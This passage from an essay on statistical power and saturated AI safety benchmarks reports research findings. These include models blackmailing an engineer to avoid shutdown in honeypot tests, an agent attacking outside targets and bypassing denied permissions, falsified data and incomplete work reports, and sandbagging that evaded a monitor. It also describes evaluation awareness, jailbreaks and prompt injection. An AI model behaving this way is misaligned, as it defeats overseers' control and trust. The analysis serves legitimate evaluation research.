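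*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an evaluation that gave a different ranking when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

### Splitting a test by difficulty

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divided MATH problems into five difficulty levels and used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of a model on each level. The five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model averaged between 78.6% and 80.1%, but their scores on the hardest level ranged from 52% to 64%.

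This shows how an average can hide a gap, but the gap is misleadingly large because the copy that scored 64% had trained on the problems in that test. The other four scored between 52% and 57%.

Chen and colleagues also used a separate test with equal numbers of questions from each level. The five 7-billion-parameter copies scored between 47.5% and 55% on the hardest level. All the scores are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests that each level had 40 questions and that this range amounts to three questions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the copy trained on the easiest problems scored 32.5% on the hardest level and the copy trained on the hardest problems scored 47.5%, a difference of only six questions. The scores are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the saved version of each copy that scored best on this same test.

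Reporting scores by difficulty is still good practice, but comparisons within a level have less statistical power. If a test's questions are split equally among five levels, the minimum detectable difference within a level is about 2.2 times that of the whole test, assuming the same variance. A test that will report each level separately needs enough questions in each one.

Chen and colleagues claim more broadly that current benchmarks can't reliably distinguish further progress in reinforcement learning. They found that training on the test questions gave almost no advantage over training on the official training set. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.4% before training, 91.7% after training on the training set, and 91.9% after training on the test questions.

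This parity may reflect good generalization rather than a fault in the test, because reinforcement learning may teach methods that work equally well on both sets of questions. In the same experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 83.0% on GSM8K after training on a tenth of the data and 87.0% after training on all of it. The reported margins of error, about half a point or less, come from repeated tests of finished models and leave out variation between training runs. Even so, the four-point difference is evidence that GSM8K can be useful for some comparisons of training methods.

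### How tuning can create or erase a difference

The most important settings that a developer must choose for DPO include the learning rate and $\beta$. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied both on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and tested the resulting models on eleven benchmarks.

One measure was Elo, a rating based on another language model's judgments of head-to-head comparisons between answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO gained 176 points over the supervised fine-tuning it started from, but some of the worst settings left the model below its starting point. Depending on the settings, a researcher could therefore conclude that DPO greatly improves the model or that it makes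 the model worse.

Using the same settings for every model doesn't make a comparison fair. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine combinations of settings at each model size, using four tests of chat quality. The two smallest models had similar rankings, as did the three largest, but every correlation between a small model's ranking and a large model's was negative. The rankings also changed with the training data. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the combination that was best overall with one dataset was the worst of the nine with another.

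This offers another possible explanation for SimPO's reversal. Li used the same learning rate at every size and default settings for the DPO variants, and those settings may suit SimPO better on the larger model. Li considers it unlikely that tuning would change the conclusion about the 20 variants, but ORPO was already 4.1 points ahead without tuning. Mahadik and colleagues tested only DPO, so their results don't show which variants would gain most from tuning.

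Uneven tuning can also make equally good methods look different. Suppose a researcher tries nine equally good settings for a new method, runs each once and reports the best score, but runs the old method only once. If the standard deviation between runs is 2.27 points, as Li reports for DPO, the new method would appear to lead by about 3.4 points on average. Mahadik and colleagues ran each combination with a single seed, so luck probably accounts for some of their 295-point gap too.

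A fairer comparison gives each method the same tuning budget, then retrains the chosen settings with new seeds and tests them on questions that weren't used to choose them. Short runs can reduce the compute needed. About 30% of the way through training, the ranking of settings across all eleven benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. Choosing at that point would have found the best final setting for the 4-billion-parameter model, whereas the setting that worked best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the larger one.

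## Safety tests on which differently trained models all score near perfect

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on training and safety tests, when they release a major model. OpenAI's cards show that one kind of safety test stopped distinguishing between models. In the o1 card, from December 2024, the models scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on a standard test of whether they avoid producing forbidden content, but their scores differed substantially on a harder test. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes the standard test as relatively saturated and no longer useful for tracking small changes in safety.

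### Differences in the last percentage point

In the same card, OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking with its predecessor, o3, on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Each score is the share of answers that were not unsafe.

| Type of request | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 98.5% | 99.5% | 67% |
| Violence | 99.2% | 99.9% | 88% |
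| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 99.5% | 99.9% | 80% |
| Sexual content | 99.1% | 99.5% | 44% |

OpenAI concluded that the two models were generally on par. That conclusion is fair if the scores are compared in percentage points, but GPT-5 Thinking failed about a third as often as the other model on nonviolent crime. On a test of medium difficulty, the same difference in log-odds would mean scores of 75% and 50%. The table has no margins of error, and reliably detecting the one-point gap on nonviolent crime would take about 1,550 prompts per model.

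GPT-5 Thinking and o3 scored far apart on tests that o3 often failed. When OpenAI asked questions about charts but removed the images, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 9%. When the browsing tools were broken, the rates were 61% and 11%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking to admit when a tool or an input was missing. These tests resemble that training, so they may exaggerate how much more honest GPT-5 Thinking is than o3 in other situations.

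### A harder test and how quickly it filled up

To replace the standard test, OpenAI used Production Benchmarks, a set of long conversations modeled on difficult cases from real use. Another language model grades the answers. On this test, the fast version of GPT-5 did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation.

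A year later, most scores on the harder test were also high. The table shows four successive models' scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). Sol is the largest GPT-5.6 model.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 99.0% | 100% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
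| Hate | 80.8% | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 97.3% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |

OpenAI found that the GPT-5.6 models performed similarly to their predecessors except on gore. The models may look similar partly because the samples are small. All the extremism scores in the card are consistent with a test of 53 conversations, and all the gore scores with a test of 65. If those are the real sizes, the fall from 100% to 92.5% on extremism is a difference of four conversations and is not statistically significant. For two models that score about 95% on 53 conversations, the minimum detectable difference is about 12 points. Even Sol's fall on gore is only six conversations, although the two smaller GPT-5.6 models did significantly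 worse than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also estimated how Sol would behave in ordinary use. It took a sample of past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automated grader to look for violations. Forbidden sexual content appeared in 0.07% of Sol's replies, up from 0.05% of GPT-5.5's, even though Sol scored slightly better on the sexual category of the benchmark. The rise may be noise, since OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for testing many categories. But it could also be real, because a model can be safer than another on a set of hard cases and less safe in ordinary conversations, which contain different requests.

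Other safety tests have also reached their ceiling. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI replaced its old jailbreak test with one that uses longer, more sophisticated attacks. Performance on the new test improved greatly from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and less from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The same card includes two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The questions in these two tests came from the same data that OpenAI used for training, so, as the company acknowledged, the scores don't show whether a model can resist new attacks.

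By September, OpenAI had dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on tests introduced only two months earlier with GPT-5.6. Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions, up from 96.23% for Sol, and 99.99% of users' direct attempts to override the developer's instructions. In a test from Gray Swan, an outside testing company, attackers given 15 attempts per scenario still succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra, down from 27.0% against Sol.

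### Tests made from earlier models' failures

OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled poorly. This keeps scores below the ceiling for a while, but it can bias comparisons between old and new models.

Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, and they share 500 of those failures. A developer turns the old model's 1,000 failures into a test. If both models answer as they did before, the old one scores 0% and the new one 50%. They are equally safe, but the test leaves out the 500 conversations on which only the new model fails.

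In practice the old model would score above zero, because models' answers vary and some of its failures happened by chance. The bias also shrinks if the developer collects failures from several models. The bias still makes a tie worrying, because a new model that only matches the old model on that model's worst cases probably fails more often overall.

The Astra card describes a test in which OpenAI gave GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that the two older models, GPT-5.5 and Sol, would therefore be expected to have lower refusal rates. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which helps to show that Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks but doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage. Astra also did better than its predecessors in a separate, fairer test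 in which attackers adapted to each model's replies.

### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

A near-perfect score can also mislead when training covered the same kind of situation as the test. The clearest experiment on this is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers studied their own company's models.

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop a failure that Anthropic had found in Claude 4 and in other companies' models. In fictional scenarios where a model worked as an agent with tools such as email, it sometimes did serious harm to reach its goal or avoid being replaced. In one scenario, it could blackmail the engineer who planned to shut it down. Researchers call a scenario that tempts a model to misbehave a honeypot. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often the model misbehaved in three honeypots, which involved blackmail,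 sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, and averaged the three rates.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented scenarios similar to the honeypots, keeping only examples in which the model resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. They then had the model write its replies under extra instructions about transparency, rules and human authority, and removed the instructions before training. These replies more often discussed the model's values and reasons instead of just ignoring the temptation, and training on them worked much better.

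The last method in the table used a different kind of conversation, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the model helps the user think it through. The model has no tools and doesn't face the dilemma itself.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of training data | Rate of taking the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model resists | 30 million | 15% |
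| Similar scenarios, model resists and reasons about values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods look equally good on the honeypots, though the advice dataset is 28 times smaller. Kutasov and colleagues then gave the models an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of bad behavior. The model trained on advice showed the least misaligned behavior overall, ahead of the models trained on either amount of honeypot-like data.

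The difference between the methods appeared on a held-out evaluation, meaning a test unlike the training data of either method. A larger set of honeypots would not have revealed it. With enough scenarios, researchers could tell a rate of 1.0% from one of 1.2%, but they would still be measuring behavior in situations that one method had trained on directly.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on honeypot-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model in situations very different from that training. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the released models differ in many other ways, including size. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like scenarios risky in this case because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much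 in general.

The experiment doesn't prove that the advice data worked better because it was less like the test. Claude also rewrote each reply in the advice data to fit the constitution, Anthropic's written description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate of taking the bait was 19%, almost as high as without any extra training. A fair comparison would require rewriting the honeypot replies in the same way.

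Leaving out a different step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the failure rate on the honeypots from about 1% to 2%. The difference was within the error bars, but by the usual formula, detecting a change of that size would take about 2,300 test runs per model. Scores on the honeypots are too close to the ceiling to show whether the step halves the failure rate or has no effect.

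### Refusals and safe-completions

The GPT-5 card describes a change in training method that a standard refusal test would mostly miss. Refusal training teaches a model to help fully if a request is allowed and to decline otherwise. OpenAI's newer method, safe-completions, teaches it to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. For example, if asked about a dangerous chemical, the model might explain the general principles but leave out details that would help someone make a weapon.

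OpenAI compared safe-completions with refusal training in controlled experiments, and also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, which had refusal training. In both comparisons, safe-completions made answers safer and substantially more helpful. The safety gain was especially clear on dual-use requests, such as questions about biology or computer security whose answers could be used for good or harm. Refusal training already worked well on openly malicious requests, so a test of only those requests would have had little room to show an improvement.

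The remaining failures were also less severe under safe-completions. On a pass-or-fail test, two models that each give unsafe answers 1% of the time get the same score, even if one reveals a minor detail and the other gives complete instructions.

The results for released models are more mixed. GPT-5 Thinking was on par with o3 in many categories of the Production Benchmarks. The fast version of GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on requests for help with wrongdoing and significantly worse on hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI credits safe-completions for the gains, but the two models also differ in other ways.

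### Stories about good and bad AIs

Another comparison, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), found a clear gap between models on tests similar to their training, but the gap mostly disappeared on less similar tests. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. In this stage, OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic documents, including stories, news articles and textbook chapters, about AIs that choose to behave well. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and gave a third no midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning training, without any safety training that might have hidden the effect of the documents.

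On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. The gap was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which are a little further from the training data. It was also smaller than in earlier work by another group, whose models scored about 60% after bad examples and 75% after good ones.

OpenAI's models scored much higher overall, so part of that shrinkage could be a ceiling effect. Doubling the odds of a good answer raises a score of 60% to 75%, but raises a score of 90% only to 94.7%.

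The models mostly tied on seven sets of chat tests, which covered topics such as deception, harmful advice and removing safety checks. The exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the model trained on documents about good AIs behaved better, and a test of sustained concern for human well-being, where the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better. Both models did at least as well as the one with no midtraining. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have mattered more than whether the AIs in them behaved well.

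The three models did not rank in a consistent order on tests with agents. The model trained on good examples was best at avoiding collusion and falsified logs, but worst at honestly checking a long document. The models' average scores across these tests were not significantly different.

These ties are more informative than ties on a saturated test. Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, so most of the tests had room to show a change. This is a rough positive control, but it only shows that the tests could detect effects as large as that of reinforcement learning. OpenAI also trained just one model for each condition, so it could not measure how much results vary between runs.

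Kutasov and colleagues had better results with a similar idea. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AIs, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The two studies used different documents, models and later training, but their results partly agree on blackmail, one of the two chat tests on which OpenAI found a difference. OpenAI's result is therefore stronger evidence against the particular documents it used than against the whole approach.

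### Predicting what happens under further training

Two models can also behave equally well in tests but respond very differently to later training. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied this in 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train each model to please simulated users. Some users wanted approval for a harmful choice, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. A model could earn a high reward by encouraging them, or in harmless ways such as asking thoughtful questions.

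The researchers measured how much more harmful a model's replies were to these users than to more cautious ones in three settings: a therapy chatbot, a general advice chatbot and conversations about politics. In the therapy setting, versions of Qwen1.5 with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a difference of zero, so a test before training would have found them equally safe. By the end of training they had diverged substantially, and the 4-billion-parameter version exploited vulnerable users more than even the two smaller models in its family.

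Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether any of seven existing safety benchmarks predicted this harm, and concluded that most did not. The exception was a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Models with better sycophancy scores became much less harmful in the general advice setting, with a rank correlation of −0.87. The correlation in the therapy setting was +0.31 and not significant.

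Because the study had only 11 models, a true correlation of 0.5 would be statistically significant only about a third of the time, and 80% power would require a true correlation of about 0.76. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and harm in the therapy setting was −0.09, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.65 to 0.54.

Better scores on a benchmark for discrimination correlated significantly with less harm in therapy and more harm in political conversations. Testing seven benchmarks in three settings gives 21 correlations, so about one would be significant by chance. The results are good evidence that none of the seven strongly predicts harm in all three settings, but they can't show that the benchmarks have no predictive value.

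### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by looking for signs of it in the reasoning a model writes before answering. This method can miss cases, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Recognition can make an unsafe model look like a safer one. Suppose a model would fail in a share $f$ of real situations, recognizes a share $r$ of tests, and never fails when it recognizes one. Its measured failure rate is then

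$$f_{\text{test}} = (1 - r)\,f$$

Suppose model A fails 4% of the time in real use but never fails a test it recognizes. If it recognizes half of its tests, it will fail 2% of them. Model B, which fails 2% of the time in real use and never recognizes a test, gets the same score. Asking both models more questions would measure their scores more precisely, but it wouldn't show that A fails twice as often in real use.

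In 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw signs that the model recognized it was being tested. The figure was 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort and 50.6% for Astra at its highest effort. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Chance can't explain a difference this large. But according to the GPT-6 Astra card, Apollo believed that Astra's low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra recognized the tests so often and the testing period was short.

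Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse, because a model that thinks a situation is fake may assume nobody can be hurt and act carelessly. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went outside the task and attacked other targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced the attacks. It is therefore unclear whether Astra would have behaved the same way on real systems.

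OpenAI suggests treating tests that a model reasons about in this way much like tests whose questions have leaked into its training data. The problem appears to be growing, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that the two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, although the newer one was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Commenting on the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argues that similar scores are bad news because tests become more misleading as models improve. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it, because a model that had stayed equally safe could also produce them.

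### Ceilings in tests of dangerous abilities

Developers also test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. If a model fails at tasks much easier than a real attack, that is evidence that it couldn't carry out the attack. Once it passes nearly all of these tasks, the developer no longer has that evidence.

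When a model gets a perfect score, its developer needs harder tests or has to rely on safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access. The score doesn't prove that the model could do great harm in practice, because a test may leave out many of the obstacles in a real attack. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 Thinking could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it applied the safeguards for models with that ability.

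OpenAI reported that Astra, without the restrictions that apply to ordinary users, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The company was concerned that the vulnerabilities might have appeared in the training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

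noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on the original version and 39.0% on the new one, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 11.5%. The original could separate these two models, but no later model could score above Astra on it. The new version leaves room for higher scores. Twenty vulnerabilities is a small sample, though, and repeated attempts at the same ones don't substitute for a larger one.

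A low score is reassuring only if the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, when told to sandbag, could do so in ways that a monitor designed to detect it missed. OpenAI's biology tests showed little change from the previous model, while one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that Astra recognized the tests and held back. A simpler explanation is that the tests measure different skills, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

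### How much of the progress is real

High scores on a refusal test partly reflect real progress, because models became very good at refusing the plainly harmful requests the test measures. Improvements outside the saturated tests are better evidence that models have become safer more generally.

 

OpenAI, for example, tested models for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages, where a lower score is better. The fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, about a third of GPT-4o's 0.145. OpenAI had used a similar score as a reward in training, which makes this result less convincing by itself. But early measurements of real conversations also showed sycophancy falling, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

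Astra's results include some tests that OpenAI built after training had finished. In one, models doing office work ran into a warning or a denied permission. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Both models scored far from perfect, so the test can show Astra's improvement and its remaining failures.

The largest comparison used 54,218 past coding tasks by OpenAI employees. Sol and Astra each continued the same tasks in a simulated workspace, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission. It flagged Sol on 73 tasks (0.135%) and Astra on 34 (0.063%). Both models avoided these flags in more than 99.8% of tasks, so a test of a thousand tasks would probably have shown a tie. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power takes about 30,000 tasks per model, which this comparison exceeded.

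Astra showed signs of recognizing the simulation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. If Astra recognized the simulation in other tasks without showing it, that could explain some of the remaining difference. Coding tasks inside one company are also a narrow sample of how people use the model.

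## Ways to make a saturated test informative again

Developers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, as OpenAI did, but good questions take time to write and models soon learn to answer them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from existing tests. They pick the questions that separate models best, compare models' answers to questions they all get right, require a model to succeed many times in a row, or report results on another scale. Some of these methods add information about the models, while others only make the same information easier to collect or read.

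### Choosing the questions that separate models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated the difficulty and discrimination of about 5,000 questions in eight safety benchmarks, using the answers of up to 192 language models. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. Since a question's information grows with the square of its discrimination, a few questions can provide most of the information that distinguishes models.

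An adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. Suppose the test starts with an ability estimate of 0 for the model and can choose from four questions.

| Question | Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of a safe answer | Information at the start | After a safe answer to B | After an unsafe answer to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
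| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.79 | | |
| C | 2.0 | −2.0 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.2 | 14% | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The program picks B because B's higher discrimination outweighs question A's closer match to the ability estimate. If the model answers B safely, the estimate rises to 0.75 and D becomes the most informative question. If it answers unsafely, the estimate falls to −0.32 and A comes next. These updates assume that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, which stops a single answer from moving the estimate too far. The program repeats the step until it has asked a set number of questions.

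With about ten questions chosen this way, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated full scores on three of the benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random questions. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings, at 1% to 3% of the cost. The advantage shrank quickly as the number of questions increased, and at 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

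Spagliardi and colleagues applied the same two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks two months earlier, and their results varied even more. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 questions, six adaptively chosen questions gave a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. On HarmBench, 17 random questions did slightly better than 17 adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive selection reached only 0.82 with 3,000.

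These methods mainly reduce the amount of testing needed. Ten questions can't contain more information than the full test they came from, so if a whole benchmark is too easy to separate two training methods, its ten best questions will be too. Adaptive testing also gives each model different questions, which loses much of the benefit of pairing. For comparing two methods, a fixed set of informative questions is usually better, and the developer can use the saved resources for more training runs.

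A more useful finding for such comparisons is that the eight benchmarks measure more than one thing. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, while three explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Some statistical criteria supported two factors and others three, but none supported one. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. Two training methods could therefore differ greatly in strictness and still tie on the average of the two benchmarks. Reporting the two scores separately would reveal the difference, but adding questions to both benchmarks wouldn't.

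### Failures that earlier models never had

A test made of questions that separated past models may miss a failure that only a new training method causes. Suppose that, in a pool of 1,000 harmful requests, a new method makes a model comply with 20 that every earlier model refused. Those 20 requests did not separate the earlier models, so the test would leave them all out. A random sample of 50 requests from the pool would include at least one of them almost two-thirds of the time.

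Neither study answers this objection. Both tested their selected questions on models left out of the fitting, but they picked those models at random from the same collection, so many were closely related to models used to choose the questions. Neither study held out all the models trained with a particular method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen questions may not stay informative for future models, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn that a question's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models tested.

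Models with equal ability scores can also get different results on many questions. Among 8,911 pairs of models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 that a 40-question test could not separate on any of the benchmarks. The models in those pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 questions. Some of this is noise, because when models answered the same questions again, their results changed on 2.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 25% in another.

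The estimates of discrimination are unreliable. When the researchers split the models into two halves, the 25 AdvBench questions that looked best in one half kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates toward typical values raised this to 68%. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, explain that the problem is widespread because AI benchmarks have far more questions and fewer test-takers than the human exams these methods were developed for, and because the models' abilities are often skewed or clustered.

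A sensible precaution is to combine the chosen questions with a random sample of the rest. Another is to look for odd patterns, such as a model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this check to look for sandbagging on HarmBench. It caught 80% to 100% of runs in which a prompt made the model unusually cautious on only some questions, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Unusual failures caused by a new training method might produce a similar pattern, but only if the test includes requests that trigger them.

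### Comparing right answers with each other

When every model gets a question right, the score can't show which model is better, but the solutions might. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested this by recreating saturation from past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, the saturated test consisted of the questions that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. The harder questions served only to measure each new model's true ability. The task was to predict that ability from the new model's correct solutions to the easy questions.

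The best approach was pairwise judging, in which another language model compares two solutions to the same problem for signs of greater ability. The researchers used older models of known ability to convert these judgments into ability estimates. Over 16 new models, the average squared error was 0.26 (a typical error of about 0.5 units of ability), compared with 1.37 (about 1.2 units) for a baseline that gave every new model the older models' average ability. Scoring each solution on its own gave an average squared error of 1.01, which was not significantly better than the baseline.

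The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. A baseline that included the usual rate of progress would probably have done better. Pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline only in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where it fell from 1.39 to 0.26.

With an error of half a unit, pairwise judging can still separate many successive generations of models, but the error is large for comparing training methods. If the errors for two models were independent, the estimated gap between them would typically be off by about 0.7 units. Pairwise judging could therefore easily miss a true gap of half a unit, which raises a score from 50% to 62% on medium questions with a discrimination of 1. Errors for two closely related models might partly cancel, and comparing their solutions directly might be more sensitive,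 but the study tested neither possibility.

The judges did worst when the training method changed. In early 2025, the new models included five trained to reason at length before answering. In mathematics, the judges underestimated these models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three new models without such training. Hiding the reasoning from the judges only about halved the error. Judges calibrated on models trained in one way may therefore be least reliable when a developer tries a new training method.

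Adding questions doesn't average out a judge's consistent preference for one model's style, just as it doesn't average out the luck of a training seed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that, on three of four benchmarks, two judges with 30 questions were more reliable than one judge with any number of questions. On the fourth, a single judge needed 153 questions to match them.

### Requiring success every time

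*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. The benchmark has 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try, those five averaged 85.8%.

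If a model answers correctly with probability $p$ and its tries are independent, its chance of $k$ right answers in a row is $p^k$. The table applies this to the earlier example of two methods that score 99.0% and 99.4%.

| Right answers required | Score of A | Score of B | Gap in points | Groups per method for 80% power | Answers per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 0.4 | 8,200 | 8,200 |
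| 4 | 96.1% | 97.6% | 1.5 | 2,100 | 8,300 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 90.7% | 5.5 | 540 | 8,600 |
| 64 | 52.6% | 67.6% | 15.1 | 160 | 10,300 |

When tries are independent, consistency scoring widens the gap between two scores without making the difference easier to detect. Requiring all 64 answers in a group to succeed moves both scores to the middle of the scale and makes the gap almost 40 times as large. But each group now takes 64 answers, and the total number of answers needed goes up. The stricter rule also discards some information, because a group with one mistake counts the same as a group with five.

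Requiring several successes in a row can add information when tries are not independent. Suppose two models each get 97% of answers right. The first always fails on 3% of question families and always succeeds on the rest, so it scores 97% however many successes the rule requires. The second has a 3% chance of failing on any answer, so it gets sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time. No number of single tries on new questions would separate the two models, yet they would suit different uses, because a user could learn to avoid the first model's weak spots but could not predict where the second would fail.

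The leading models in *Humanity's First Exam* fall between these extremes. With four tries at each of four variants, they would score about 61% if they failed at the same rate but independently. They scored 85.8%, so their failures must cluster in certain families.

Consistency scores need many questions to distinguish models. The benchmark has only 136 families, so a score of 86% has a standard error of about 3 points. The minimum detectable difference between two models is about 12 points, or about 8 if their results correlate at 0.5 across families. The five best models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, so the benchmark can't reliably rank most of them.

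Scoring errors also accumulate. If a grader wrongly rejects 0.5% of right answers, a perfect model would fail 7.7% of groups of sixteen. Kelly and colleagues also began each family with a question that at least one of five existing models had failed in four tries. This may disadvantage those five models relative to newer ones, as with OpenAI's tests built from earlier failures.

### Reporting the share of the gap closed

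A gain from 98% to 99% looks tiny in percentage points, but it closes half of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used this scale in work for Anthropic and its fellows program. AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. For each benchmark, with 1 as the best possible score, the researchers calculated

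$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

When the score is a share of safe answers, this is the same as the reduction in failures. The scale makes it easier to compare benchmarks with different starting points, but it becomes very unstable when the starting score is high. In each row below, training closes half the gap on a test of 500 questions. The intervals treat the two sets of answers as independent.

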